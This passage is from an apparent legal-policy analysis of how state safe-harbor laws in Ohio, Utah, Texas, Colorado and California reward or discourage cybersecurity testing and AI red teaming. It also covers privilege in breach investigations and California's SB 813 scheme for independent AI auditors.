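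Utah also accepts a company's own reasonable security program in place of a published framework, but the company loses the defense if it knew of a threat and did nothing about it. A company could learn of a threat from its own testing, so one that does not intend to pay for repairs may prefer not to test.

Connecticut's law protects companies with a qualifying program only from punitive damages (Gavejian and Lazzarotti, 2021). This protection doesn't cover gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct, which are the usual grounds for punitive damages.

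The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) adjusts its requirements to a company's size. A company with fewer than 20 employees may need little more than password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more must meet a full framework. In *Texas Provides Small Businesses With Limited Immunity For Some Data Breaches*, Hansen (2025) calls the Texas law the weakest of the state laws because punitive damages are rarely an issue in breach lawsuits and people are less likely to sue companies this small. Hansen's firm defends companies and favors broader protection.

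Tennessee's law does not require a company to take any steps to qualify for protection. A company that never tests its systems gets the same protection as a careful one, unless its neglect amounts to gross negligence. The protection is valuable because few people lose enough in a data breach to sue on their own.

Iowa went to the opposite extreme in 2023 by requiring a company that wants to use its defense to spend at least as much on security as its maximum probable loss. A company that could lose $5 million in a breach therefore has to spend at least $5 million. If such a breach had a one-in-ten chance each year, preventing it entirely would save the company only $500,000 a year on average.

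### How a company would prove it followed a NIST framework

Suppose hackers steal Social Security numbers from an Ohio payroll company with 300 employees, and the victims sue for negligence. The company argues that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This framework lists security outcomes, such as knowing what equipment is on the network and controlling who can log in, but lets each company decide how to achieve them. The company needs to have had its program in place at the time of the breach, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. To win, it would have to:

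1. produce the written program, with administrative safeguards such as staff training, technical ones such as encryption, and physical ones such as locked server rooms;
2. match the framework's outcomes to its own practices, with supporting records such as account lists, login settings and the results of scans for weaknesses;
3. show that its staff followed the program;
4. show that the program suited the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools;
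5. show that it had kept up with revisions. NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024 and Ohio allows one year to adapt, so the company needed to conform by February 2025.

Proving that staff followed the program may be the hardest part. If the program required closing former employees' accounts within a day, and hackers used one that had stayed open for three months, victims would argue that the company broke its own rules. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. Utah reduces this problem by requiring only reasonable compliance with the program.

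According to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process, so a company may find it hard to prove that it conforms to them. Each side would probably hire an expert. Hansen expects claimants in Texas to argue that courts cannot settle such a factual question early in a case. If Ohio courts agreed, the safe harbor defense would save companies less in legal costs than the state's legislature had hoped.

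Ohio's law gives companies a good reason to keep records of their tests, but it offers no extra benefit for finding a serious weakness and does not require them to report one.

### No known rulings or measured effects

No known court decision applies any of these laws, although Ohio's took effect in November 2018. Courts may have had few chances to apply them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) points out that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Few of the lawsuits reach document discovery, partly because claimants must first show that the breach harmed them enough to give them a right to sue. Some companies may also have used the defense to negotiate cheaper settlements, which would leave no ruling.

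No study seems to have measured whether the laws increased security spending or reduced breaches. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security calls Ohio's approach a "promising model", but the center publishes one of the frameworks that the laws reward companies for following.

The closest evidence concerns state laws that require companies to tell people about breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) compared how breaches changed in states with and without such laws, and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the stolen data. Safe harbors might work better because they offer a reward rather than impose a duty. But Ohio's defense covers only claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so, like Michigan's drug shield, it may do little to change how national companies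 behave.

### How court rulings shaped breach investigations

After a breach, a company needs to know how hackers got in. Its lawyers often hire the technical investigators because this gives the company two possible ways to keep the findings out of court. Attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant's work if it helps a lawyer give legal advice. Work-product immunity covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither is meant to cover an investigation the company would have carried out anyway for business reasons.

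In 2019, Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and together they hired the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The court found that the bank had failed to show that, without the prospect of a lawsuit, Mandiant would have written a substantially different report or none at all. Mandiant had agreed before the breach to do almost identical work, and the bank had shared the report with its board and dozens of technical employees.

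*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper to the privilege study, reports that five insurers listed the law firm Clark Hill as an approved adviser for breach victims. In 2021, the firm lost a similar dispute over its own breach. A federal court in Washington ruled that Clark Hill had really wanted the investigators' security expertise, not help with legal advice. The investigators' report recommended improvements, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

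The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed often cited the Capital One ruling, and their precautions closely match the facts that have counted against companies in court:

| Fact that weakened the claim to confidentiality | Precaution that some lawyers take |
|---|---|
| The investigators already worked for the company | Hire new investigators or sign a new contract |
| The report reached many employees or outsiders | Limit it to a few decision-makers |
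| The report recommended improvements | Leave recommendations out or give them orally |
| The company paid from its business budget | Pay from the legal budget or through the law firm |

These precautions can slow the investigation or make it less useful. For example, new investigators have to learn the company's network while the hackers may still be inside it.

In theory, a company could run two investigations, one for its business and one for its lawyers. Target did this after a 2013 breach, and a court protected the lawyers' investigation. But the payment card companies had required Target to commission the business investigation, and the lawyers in the study considered it too expensive to run two just for confidentiality.

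### What investigators leave unwritten

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, 28 of them with lawyers and most of the rest with investigators and insurers. They also coded 23 lawyers' answers to 24 questions. All 23 said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter did afterward. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

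Several lawyers were less likely to ask for a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so companies have less of a written record of the failures they most need to learn from.

When lawyers do want a report, they usually help edit it. A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers also did not want written recommendations. One worried that investigators would suggest nine improvements, the client would make three, and hackers would later exploit one of the remaining gaps.

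Many lawyers thought oral recommendations were enough. Investigators disagreed, and one said that if a company needs to block 7,000 internet addresses, it is impractical to read them aloud. Investigators also said that IT departments need written recommendations to persuade senior managers to pay for improvements. Some lawyers replied that the recommendations were often boilerplate or attempts to sell more services.

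Insurers rarely see the findings either. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest US cyber insurers received an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. This makes it harder for the insurer to learn which security measures work.

The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, because the lawyers described their own practices and investigators gave similar accounts. They are weaker evidence that these practices make companies less secure, because Woods and colleagues did not measure security outcomes and doubted that their interviewees could reliably identify what caused them. Woods told The Stack that the most extreme practices are much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. His impression, though not based on measurement, supports the view that fear of lawsuits drives these practices.

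### Tests before a breach

Pre-deployment evaluations of AI models resemble the security tests companies run before a breach more than the investigations they run afterward. Courts rarely let companies keep those security tests confidential. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 breach. The court didn't allow it because the audits were a normal part of the company's business, even though lawyers had supervised them.

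Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed nevertheless thought fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from testing, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the legal risk. This supports the court's reasoning about routine safety reviews in *Dowling*. But the researchers did not interview companies' general counsel, and outside lawyers and investigators may never hear about a test a company decided not to run.

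Lawyers influence the written record of these tests. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" from assessments before clients saw them. After a test with terrible results, another told the testers to leave their report as a draft. Toning down a report may make repairs seem less urgent.

### A new privilege in exchange for disclosure

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for breach investigations that would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved. It would cover investigators' reports and messages among a company's technical staff, and the company could share them with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing protection. They also suggest an evidence rule, modeled on the one that limits the use of later repairs as evidence of fault, to stop claimants from using a company's response to a breach to prove it was careless beforehand.

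In exchange, companies would have to disclose more about what happened. One option is to extend the federal reporting duty for critical infrastructure to all severe incidents. A more ambitious system would automatically preserve server logs, copies of disks and other evidence for claimants, but would not give them the company's own analysis of it.

The proposed privilege would not cover tests run before a breach. Others have called for a privilege that would cover them, but Schwarcz and colleagues found too little evidence that companies need one. They also worried that it would hide carelessness from claimants and regulators. Some of the lawyers they interviewed disagreed and argued that the lack of privilege makes security assessments less frank.

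Lawyers who defend breached companies would probably resist forced disclosure. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) argue that lawsuits and regulators are already straining attorney-client privilege and exposing the victims of cyberattacks to more risk. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's efforts to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had suffered a cyberattack. A legislature that listened mainly to such lawyers might enact the privilege without the disclosure, leaving claimants worse off than they are now.

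Even with disclosure, claimants might have to pay experts to repeat an analysis that the company already had. Schwarcz and colleagues recognize that claimants' lawyers may lack the expertise to interpret raw data and suggest tools that would generate partly automated reports.

A new privilege may also be unnecessary in many cases. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask for written reports on incidents that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues themselves suspect that some law firms exaggerate the legal risk to protect their business.

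A privilege for investigations could also weaken the conditions in a law like Ohio's. The payroll company could show the court its security program while withholding the investigators' finding that staff had ignored it. A legislature could prevent this by requiring any company that claims the defense to hand over its investigation of the same breach. Lenders similarly lose the self-test privilege if they cite the test results in their defense. AI laws that reward developers for following NIST's AI framework would need a similar condition if developers had lawyers direct their red teaming.

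## Texas and Colorado laws that reward AI testing

Texas and Colorado have each passed an AI law with a defense for companies that find their own violations, and both defenses refer to NIST's AI frameworks. Under the Texas law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a company only has to discover the violation to use the defense. Colorado's 2024 law also required the company to cure the violation, but the legislature replaced that law before it took effect. A narrower Utah law protects suppliers of mental health chatbots if they write a safety policy that includes testing and follow it.

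### What the Texas law forbids

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) mostly forbids intentional misuse. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. A few duties don't depend on intent, such as the rule that health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

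Only the attorney general can sue under the act. State agencies can also punish businesses they license, but only after the business has been found to have violated the act and the attorney general has recommended further action.

The attorney general must give a company 60 days' written notice before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if, within that time, it cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise, it faces these penalties:

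- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a promise made to the attorney general during the notice period;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

A violation that continued for 30 days could therefore cost between $60,000 and $1.2 million in daily penalties.

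### When discovering a violation is enough

One of the two protections in Section 552.105(e) of the act applies when another person uses the defendant's system in a prohibited way. A developer gets this protection even if it never tested the system and could easily have prevented the misuse, so the protection is broader than the one Brundage and colleagues favor.

The other is when the defendant discovers a violation by one of four routes:

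1. feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred;
2. testing, including adversarial testing or red teaming;
3. following guidelines set by state agencies;
4. an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework.

The section does not require the defendant to fix the violation or report it. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) doesn't mention either duty, but its summary of the clause is too short to show what legislators intended. By contrast, EPA's penalty policy requires companies to report and correct violations, and Texas's environmental audit law gives immunity only for violations that a company discloses.

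Law firms disagree about how far the framework condition extends. It appears only in the fourth route, so a company that finds a violation through red teaming does not have to follow any framework. But the words "internal review process" come only after the long condition, so a reader can easily mistake compliance with a framework for a separate defense. The condition is easy to avoid, since an internal review that involves running the system would probably count as testing.

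The feedback route is the loosest. Read literally, it might even cover the attorney general's own notice, since the attorney general believes a violation has occurred. A court would probably reject that reading, because the attorney general has to send a notice before every lawsuit and under it no defendant could ever lose.

### What a testing defense adds to a law about intent

The discovery defense seems to be of little use except for the few duties that don't depend on intent. A company breaks the law's ban on discrimination only if it intends to discriminate, and a company with that intent doesn't need a test to find out that it is discriminating.

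It could matter if one team in a large company built a system to discriminate and another team's tests revealed this, or if a test revealed an accidental flaw that managers then left in place. The attorney general might argue that keeping the flaw showed intent, with the red team's report as the main evidence, much as Ford's crash tests helped prove malice in *Grimshaw*. The company could answer that it had discovered the violation through testing. That defense would make testing less risky, but it would protect a company that ignored the results.

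A court could avoid this outcome by treating the decision to keep the flaw as a new violation. The company would not have discovered that violation through testing, because its own managers made the decision.

The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company does not have to do anything to earn the presumption, but the presumption's value is unclear because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

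Another provision may do more to encourage companies to test AI systems before deployment. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a company can find and fix a violation before release without risking a fine under the act.

After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any limitations it knows of, so the act doesn't make test results secret. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) points out that the act doesn't let the attorney general investigate without a complaint, although the attorney general can also act on violations found in investigations under other state laws.

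Texas also rewards testing through its regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives some other laws. The state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. Participants must report every quarter on their system's performance, how they are reducing its risks and what users think of it. The state gets this information in return for the protection, but it relies on what the companies choose to report.

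### Colorado's requirement to discover and cure

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of discrimination included unlawful unequal impact as well as unequal treatment, so a company could break the law without meaning to. Testing could therefore reveal violations a company did not know about, which gave a testing defense a clearer purpose than in Texas.

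To use the defense, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation as a result of red teaming or other adversarial testing, an internal review, or feedback it encouraged from users or from businesses using its system. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework. Unlike in Texas, this second requirement applied no matter how the company discovered the violation.

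The act also contained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for companies that complied with its other duties. A business using a covered system generally had to run a risk management program and, every year, assess the system's impact and check that it was not discriminating. The presumption rewarded a company for completing these procedures even if it found nothing, whereas the defense rewarded it for fixing a violation. As explained above, an ordinary presumption of this kind adds little.

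If a developer's testing showed that its system had probably caused discrimination, the developer had a separate duty to tell the attorney general and the businesses known to be using the system within 90 days. Businesses that discovered discrimination in a system they used also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Exceptions for trade secrets and information protected by other laws might have let a company withhold red-team results if its lawyers had directed the work. The presumption and the defense applied only to lawsuits by the attorney general, so neither would have helped a company sued by a rejected job applicant under another law.

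### What following a NIST framework proves

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. The generative AI profile named in the Texas act applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Neither sets a score that a model must reach or a limit on how serious a flaw a company may leave in place. As with Ohio's cybersecurity defense, lawyers and experts would have to argue whether a company had done enough.

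Colorado's condition was stricter. A company relying on NIST's framework also had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could use a different framework only if it was at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or the attorney general had approved it. Texas requires substantial compliance with NIST's profile but also accepts any other recognized framework, regardless of how demanding it is. Both laws refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so a revision by the federal agency can change the requirements for a state defense without a vote by state legislators.

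A company could follow either framework carefully and still choose tests that find little. Requiring companies to follow a framework is therefore, by itself, weak protection against symbolic compliance. Colorado's cure requirement was a useful addition because it limited the defense to companies whose process had led them to fix a problem.

### How Colorado dropped the defense

The 2024 act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in April, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI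 Landscape*.

On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It contains neither the discover-and-cure defense nor the presumption of reasonable care. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and mainly requires companies to give people notice, explanations and a chance for human review of decisions. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

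Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give companies 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible. Companies that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period. A company that discovers a violation and does not fix it therefore risks losing its chance to cure, whereas in Texas the same discovery could give it a complete defense.

The replacement also weakens one incentive to test. Under the 2024 act, developers had to tell the businesses using their systems about known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The new law requires them to disclose only known risks, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose. But companies can still face discrimination claims under other Colorado laws, and complying with the new AI law is no defense.

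### Utah's filed testing policy

Utah's law covers chatbots that offer conversations like those with a therapist. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a supplier has an affirmative defense if it wrote a policy that meets the law's requirements, filed it with the state's consumer protection division and was fully following it at the time of the alleged violation. The supplier must also keep records of how it developed the chatbot, including its efforts to make the chatbot safe and fair.

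The policy must describe 15 procedures. One is testing, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional. The law does not specify how to measure this. Other procedures include involving licensed therapists, responding to signs of danger and preventing discrimination.

The supplier files the policy but not its test results, so the division can see what the supplier promised to test but not whether the tests found anything. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* adds that the policy doesn't have to be public. As in Ohio, a supplier that has to follow its whole policy has a reason to promise no more than the law requires.

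The defense covers only claims under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law. The statute does not support the National Law Review's broader description of the defense as covering violations of the chatbot law itself. A supplier that sells users' health information or hides that its chatbot is a machine can still be fined up to $2,500 per violation, no matter how well it tests the chatbot.

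### Three months of doing nothing

Suppose a company runs a mental health chatbot that also decides which users get a free session with a human therapist. On March 1, its red team sends the chatbot pairs of messages that differ only in the user's name. The chatbot offers a session in 60% of conversations with typically white names and 40% of those with typically Black names. The company does nothing until June 1. Assume that all three states' laws cover the company and that Colorado's 2024 act is in force.

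In Texas, the company probably did not break the law at first, because it did not intend the difference. If the attorney general argued that three months of inaction showed intent, the company could claim the discovery defense, and on a literal reading of the law it would win. Even if that defense failed, the company could still cure the violation and avoid the lawsuit. If the attorney general sent the notice on June 1, the company could fix the chatbot as late as July 30, five months after the test.

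In Colorado, the company would have no discovery defense because it did not repair the chatbot. It would also have missed the May 30 deadline for reporting the result, so it would probably have lost the presumption of reasonable care. The red team's report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger and failed to act. If the company had repaired the chatbot in April and followed a suitable framework, the same report would have helped it prove its defense.

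In Utah, the outcome would depend on the company's own policy. The company would lose the defense if it had promised to correct discriminatory outputs within 30 days, but might keep the defense if it had promised only a periodic review. Because the company must follow the whole policy, it could also lose the defense against an unrelated claim by ignoring the discrimination, such as a claim that the chatbot was practicing therapy without a license.

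| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the defense | Discovering a violation | Discovering and curing a violation, and following a framework | Filing a policy that includes testing, and following it |
| Duty to report the flaw to the state | No | Yes, within 90 days | No |
| Claims covered | The attorney general's suits under the AI act | The attorney general's suits under the AI act | Some professional licensing claims |
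| After three months of inaction | Protected, on a literal reading | Not protected | Depends on the policy |

### Enforcement so far

Colorado never enforced its 2024 act, and there is no known enforcement action under the Texas act. Investigations under the Texas act depend on a complaints website, which the state attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to set up.

Texas has instead relied on older laws. On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) reports that Paxton brought the case under consumer protection laws. Under the AI act, Texas would have had to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage suicide, and OpenAI could have tried to use the discovery defense.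 That defense applies only to suits under the act, so in this case OpenAI's test results could be evidence against the company.

Texas is also asking for more testing than the AI act requires. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to appoint an outside evaluator that would have to approve OpenAI's new models. Nathan Johnson, the Democrat elected in November to succeed Paxton as attorney general, will decide how to use both kinds of law. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that he has pledged more regulation of industry and more consumer protection.

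## California's plan to shield certified AI models, and what became law

Texas, Colorado and Utah left officials and courts to judge whether a company had done enough to qualify for a legal defense. California considered giving that job to private certifiers. The March 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 would have protected companies from most lawsuits over injuries involving a certified AI model. Legislators soon weakened the protection and later removed it. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a voluntary system for recognizing AI auditors but does not shield the companies they audit from liability.

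### A certificate as a complete defense

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI models and applications. The attorney general would designate private certifiers for three-year terms. Each applicant for this role would have to explain how it would audit developers before and after release, address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and get developers to disclose the risks they found.

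The 2025 versions called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations, a name replaced in the 2026 versions by independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVO is now the usual term for a private body that a government recognizes as qualified to assess AI systems.

Certification gave a company an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. The company had to prove only that the model held a certificate at the time of the injury. The defense applied equally to negligence and strict liability, and the only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

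The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, illustrates the effect with a hypothetical fatal accident. A developer gets its driving software certified and sells it to a company that runs self-driving cars. The buyer notices serious safety problems but still puts the cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family cannot recover damages from either company.

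If a certifier had approved the Ford Pinto under a law like this, Ford could have argued that it never intended to hurt anyone, and its crash tests might not have counted against it in court.

### The case for the shield

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certification of AI, sponsored the bill. It argued that government cannot keep up with AI and that large technology companies should not make the rules alone. Expert certifiers could update their standards as the technology changed. Because certification would be voluntary, companies needed a reason to seek it, so Fathom proposed protection from lawsuits. MeriTalk reports that Andrew Freedman, a Fathom co-founder, described tort law as an emerging obstacle to AI innovation.

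LawAI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticizes this regulatory model, traces it to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's for "private governance". Under both proposals, government-licensed private bodies would oversee developers. A group of academics and civil society experts told the Senate committee that AI's future abilities are too hard to forecast for traditional regulation to work well.

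In effect, the public would give up its right to sue after an injury in return for an inspection beforehand. This exchange makes most sense for disasters that would cost more than any developer could pay, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent them. A certifier that stopped a model from helping someone make a biological weapon would do far more good than a claim for damages afterward. The bill treated such disasters the same as ordinary accidents like the pedestrian's death, for which the exchange is much less attractive because the companies can usually afford to pay.

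Fathom's own plan was narrower than the March bill. It would have denied the defense to companies that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, probably including the company that noticed the safety problems and deployed its cars anyway.

### Why the defense could discourage testing

The Judiciary Committee's staff argued that immunity would remove most of a developer's financial reason to do more than the certifier required. They called the likely result a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

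The staff's most important objection concerned businesses that use certified models. Such a business could lose the defense only through intentional misconduct, and a test that revealed a danger might help prove that misconduct. The staff concluded that the bill would reward these businesses for not examining the models they deployed.

The plan would have given a developer more reason to test its model, at least until the model was certified. After that, the developer would have had to tell the certifier about any new risk it detected, and the certifier might have withdrawn the certificate. A developer worried about losing its certificate could have stopped looking for new risks.

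The staff also doubted that anyone would supervise the certifiers properly. Each certifier would audit its own independence every year, including its board and funding, and report the findings to the attorney general. The attorney general could reject an applicant's plan but not change it, and the bill did not specify how the office would monitor certifiers between reports.

Fathom told the staff that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers, so it stood to benefit from a law that would make certificates valuable. This gave legislators a good reason to want stricter conflict-of-interest rules, even if Fathom's arguments were sound. A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups questioned whether any existing organization except Fathom could meet the bill's requirements. It also thought the attorney general would have to designate at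 least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

### Objections from both sides of the courtroom

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary if the certifiers set good standards and harmful if they did not. Developers can already cite a good standard in their defense, so they need a statutory shield mainly when a court might find the standard too weak.

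Judging from its case for the shield, Fathom might reply that companies need to know in advance what the law requires. A certificate that a jury may disregard is worth less to a developer than one that ends the case. Leaving the question to juries does have this drawback, but the March bill would have removed it by making injured people bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

Business groups opposed the bill too, although their members could have used the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care", the standard developers had to meet, and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred to rely on established standards bodies and feared that certifiers would get too little input from industry. The bill kept certifiers independent of the industry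 because companies that help write a test can make it easier to pass. The complaint about vagueness was stronger, because a developer is unlikely to pay for a certificate if it cannot tell what the certificate requires.

### The weaker presumption of May 2025

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended May 1 version. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care until the other side introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Businesses that only used the model got no protection.

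In about five weeks, the protection had shrunk from nearly complete to very slight. The pedestrian's family could now sue the company that ran the cars as if the certificate did not exist. Their claim against the developer would be only slightly harder, because the protection was now an ordinary presumption, which adds little to a claimant's burden in a negligence case and does not affect strict liability.

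The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules that would make certifiers disclose their donors and their income from certification. This partly addressed the staff's concerns about independence.

The bill then stalled. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring back a refined version with a different kind of legal protection. But the January 2026 version contained no presumption or defense, according to the list of its provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet still opposed the bill, now complaining that it lacked "clear incentives". Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* has since presented protection from lawsuits as something a state could choose to add.

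### Certifiers that depend on their clients

Under most IVO proposals, developers choose and pay their certifiers. The Judiciary Committee's staff feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom expects competition to lead certifiers to improve their methods instead, because they are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Which of them is right probably depends on what makes a certificate valuable. If hospitals and schools buy certified products because they trust the certifier, a lax certifier damages its own business. But a legal shield is worth the same whether the certifier is strict or lax. A developer that mainly wants the shield has reason to choose the certifier most likely to approve its model, so legal protection makes lax certification more profitable.

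Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Suppose a certifier makes a profit of $3 million a year with strict standards and $5 million with lax ones, and that lax standards raise the yearly chance of significant harm from 1% to 5%. If losing its designation would cost the certifier $20 million in future profit, lax standards earn it an extra $2 million a year and add an average of 0.04 × $20 million = $800,000 a year in losses from revocation. With these invented figures, the threat of revocation would deter lax standards only if the designation were worth more than $50 million, assuming the attorney general always revoked it after significant harm.

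The attorney general might well hesitate to revoke a certifier's designation. If few organizations could qualify as certifiers, each would have many clients, and all of those clients could lose their protection if the designation were revoked. The bill also left "significant harm" undefined, and even a careful certifier could lose its designation through bad luck. Certifiers might respond by avoiding the riskiest models, which most need examination. Still, the rule had the clear merit of penalizing certifiers for missing a danger, however well they had followed their own procedures.

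Revocation would also not help the person who was hurt. Under the March version, the pedestrian's family would have lost their claim even if the certifier had been careless, and the certifier's only penalty under the bill would have been losing its designation.

LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Unlike a certifier paid by the developer, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the developer's risks. But the insurer would need access to the developer's test results, and cyber insurers seldom get the equivalent reports from companies after a breach.

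### What California enacted

The bill changed several more times in 2026. By June, it would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists only business groups as registered opponents in July, so the consumer attorneys and children's advocates had apparently dropped their opposition after the shield was removed. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards.

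GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives companies no defense, presumption or immunity for getting an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could probably have considered such an audit without this provision.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has another year to set the criteria for designating IVOs. No company has to hire one. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial incentive to favor a company, though an IVO may still be lenient to keep a client.

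The agency must establish procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that account for six kinds of problem, including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor record-keeping. Significant harm from an assessed model is no longer among them. The agency might still act on repeated failures under a broader ground covering conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence.

The sentence about lawsuits may still affect how companies use audits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned McNerney in August that companies might feel pressure to get audits "defensively". The group opposed the bill, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But in 2025, the law firm Pillsbury had already described certification as a potential "strategic asset" that could offer legal protection and a better reputation.

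The alliance also pointed out that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how. The final text doesn't either, so it is unclear which audits the sentence covers. Legislators also did not accept the alliance's request for a rule that a company's failure to get an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. An injured person could therefore argue that a careful developer would have paid for an audit, as a careful tugboat owner would have bought a radio.

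The type of audit matters more for safety. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A company with good procedures could do well in such an audit even if its model behaved badly. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom describes independent verification as a crash test of the product itself. California's IVOs must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI models, so they could offer such a test, but the law does not require one. If judges defer to procedural audits as they have deferred to employers' harassment policies, companies will have little reason to pay for a more demanding assessment.

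California dropped most of the reporting of results along with the shield, so the public will also learn less than it would have under the 2025 bill. The bill would have required certifiers to report the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they prescribed and whether developers made them. Under the law, IVOs must instead report their methods, any changes to the information in their applications, and any changes to their governance or funding that bear on their independence. The law does not make audit reports confidential, so a developer that expects bad findings still has a legal reason not to commission an audit.

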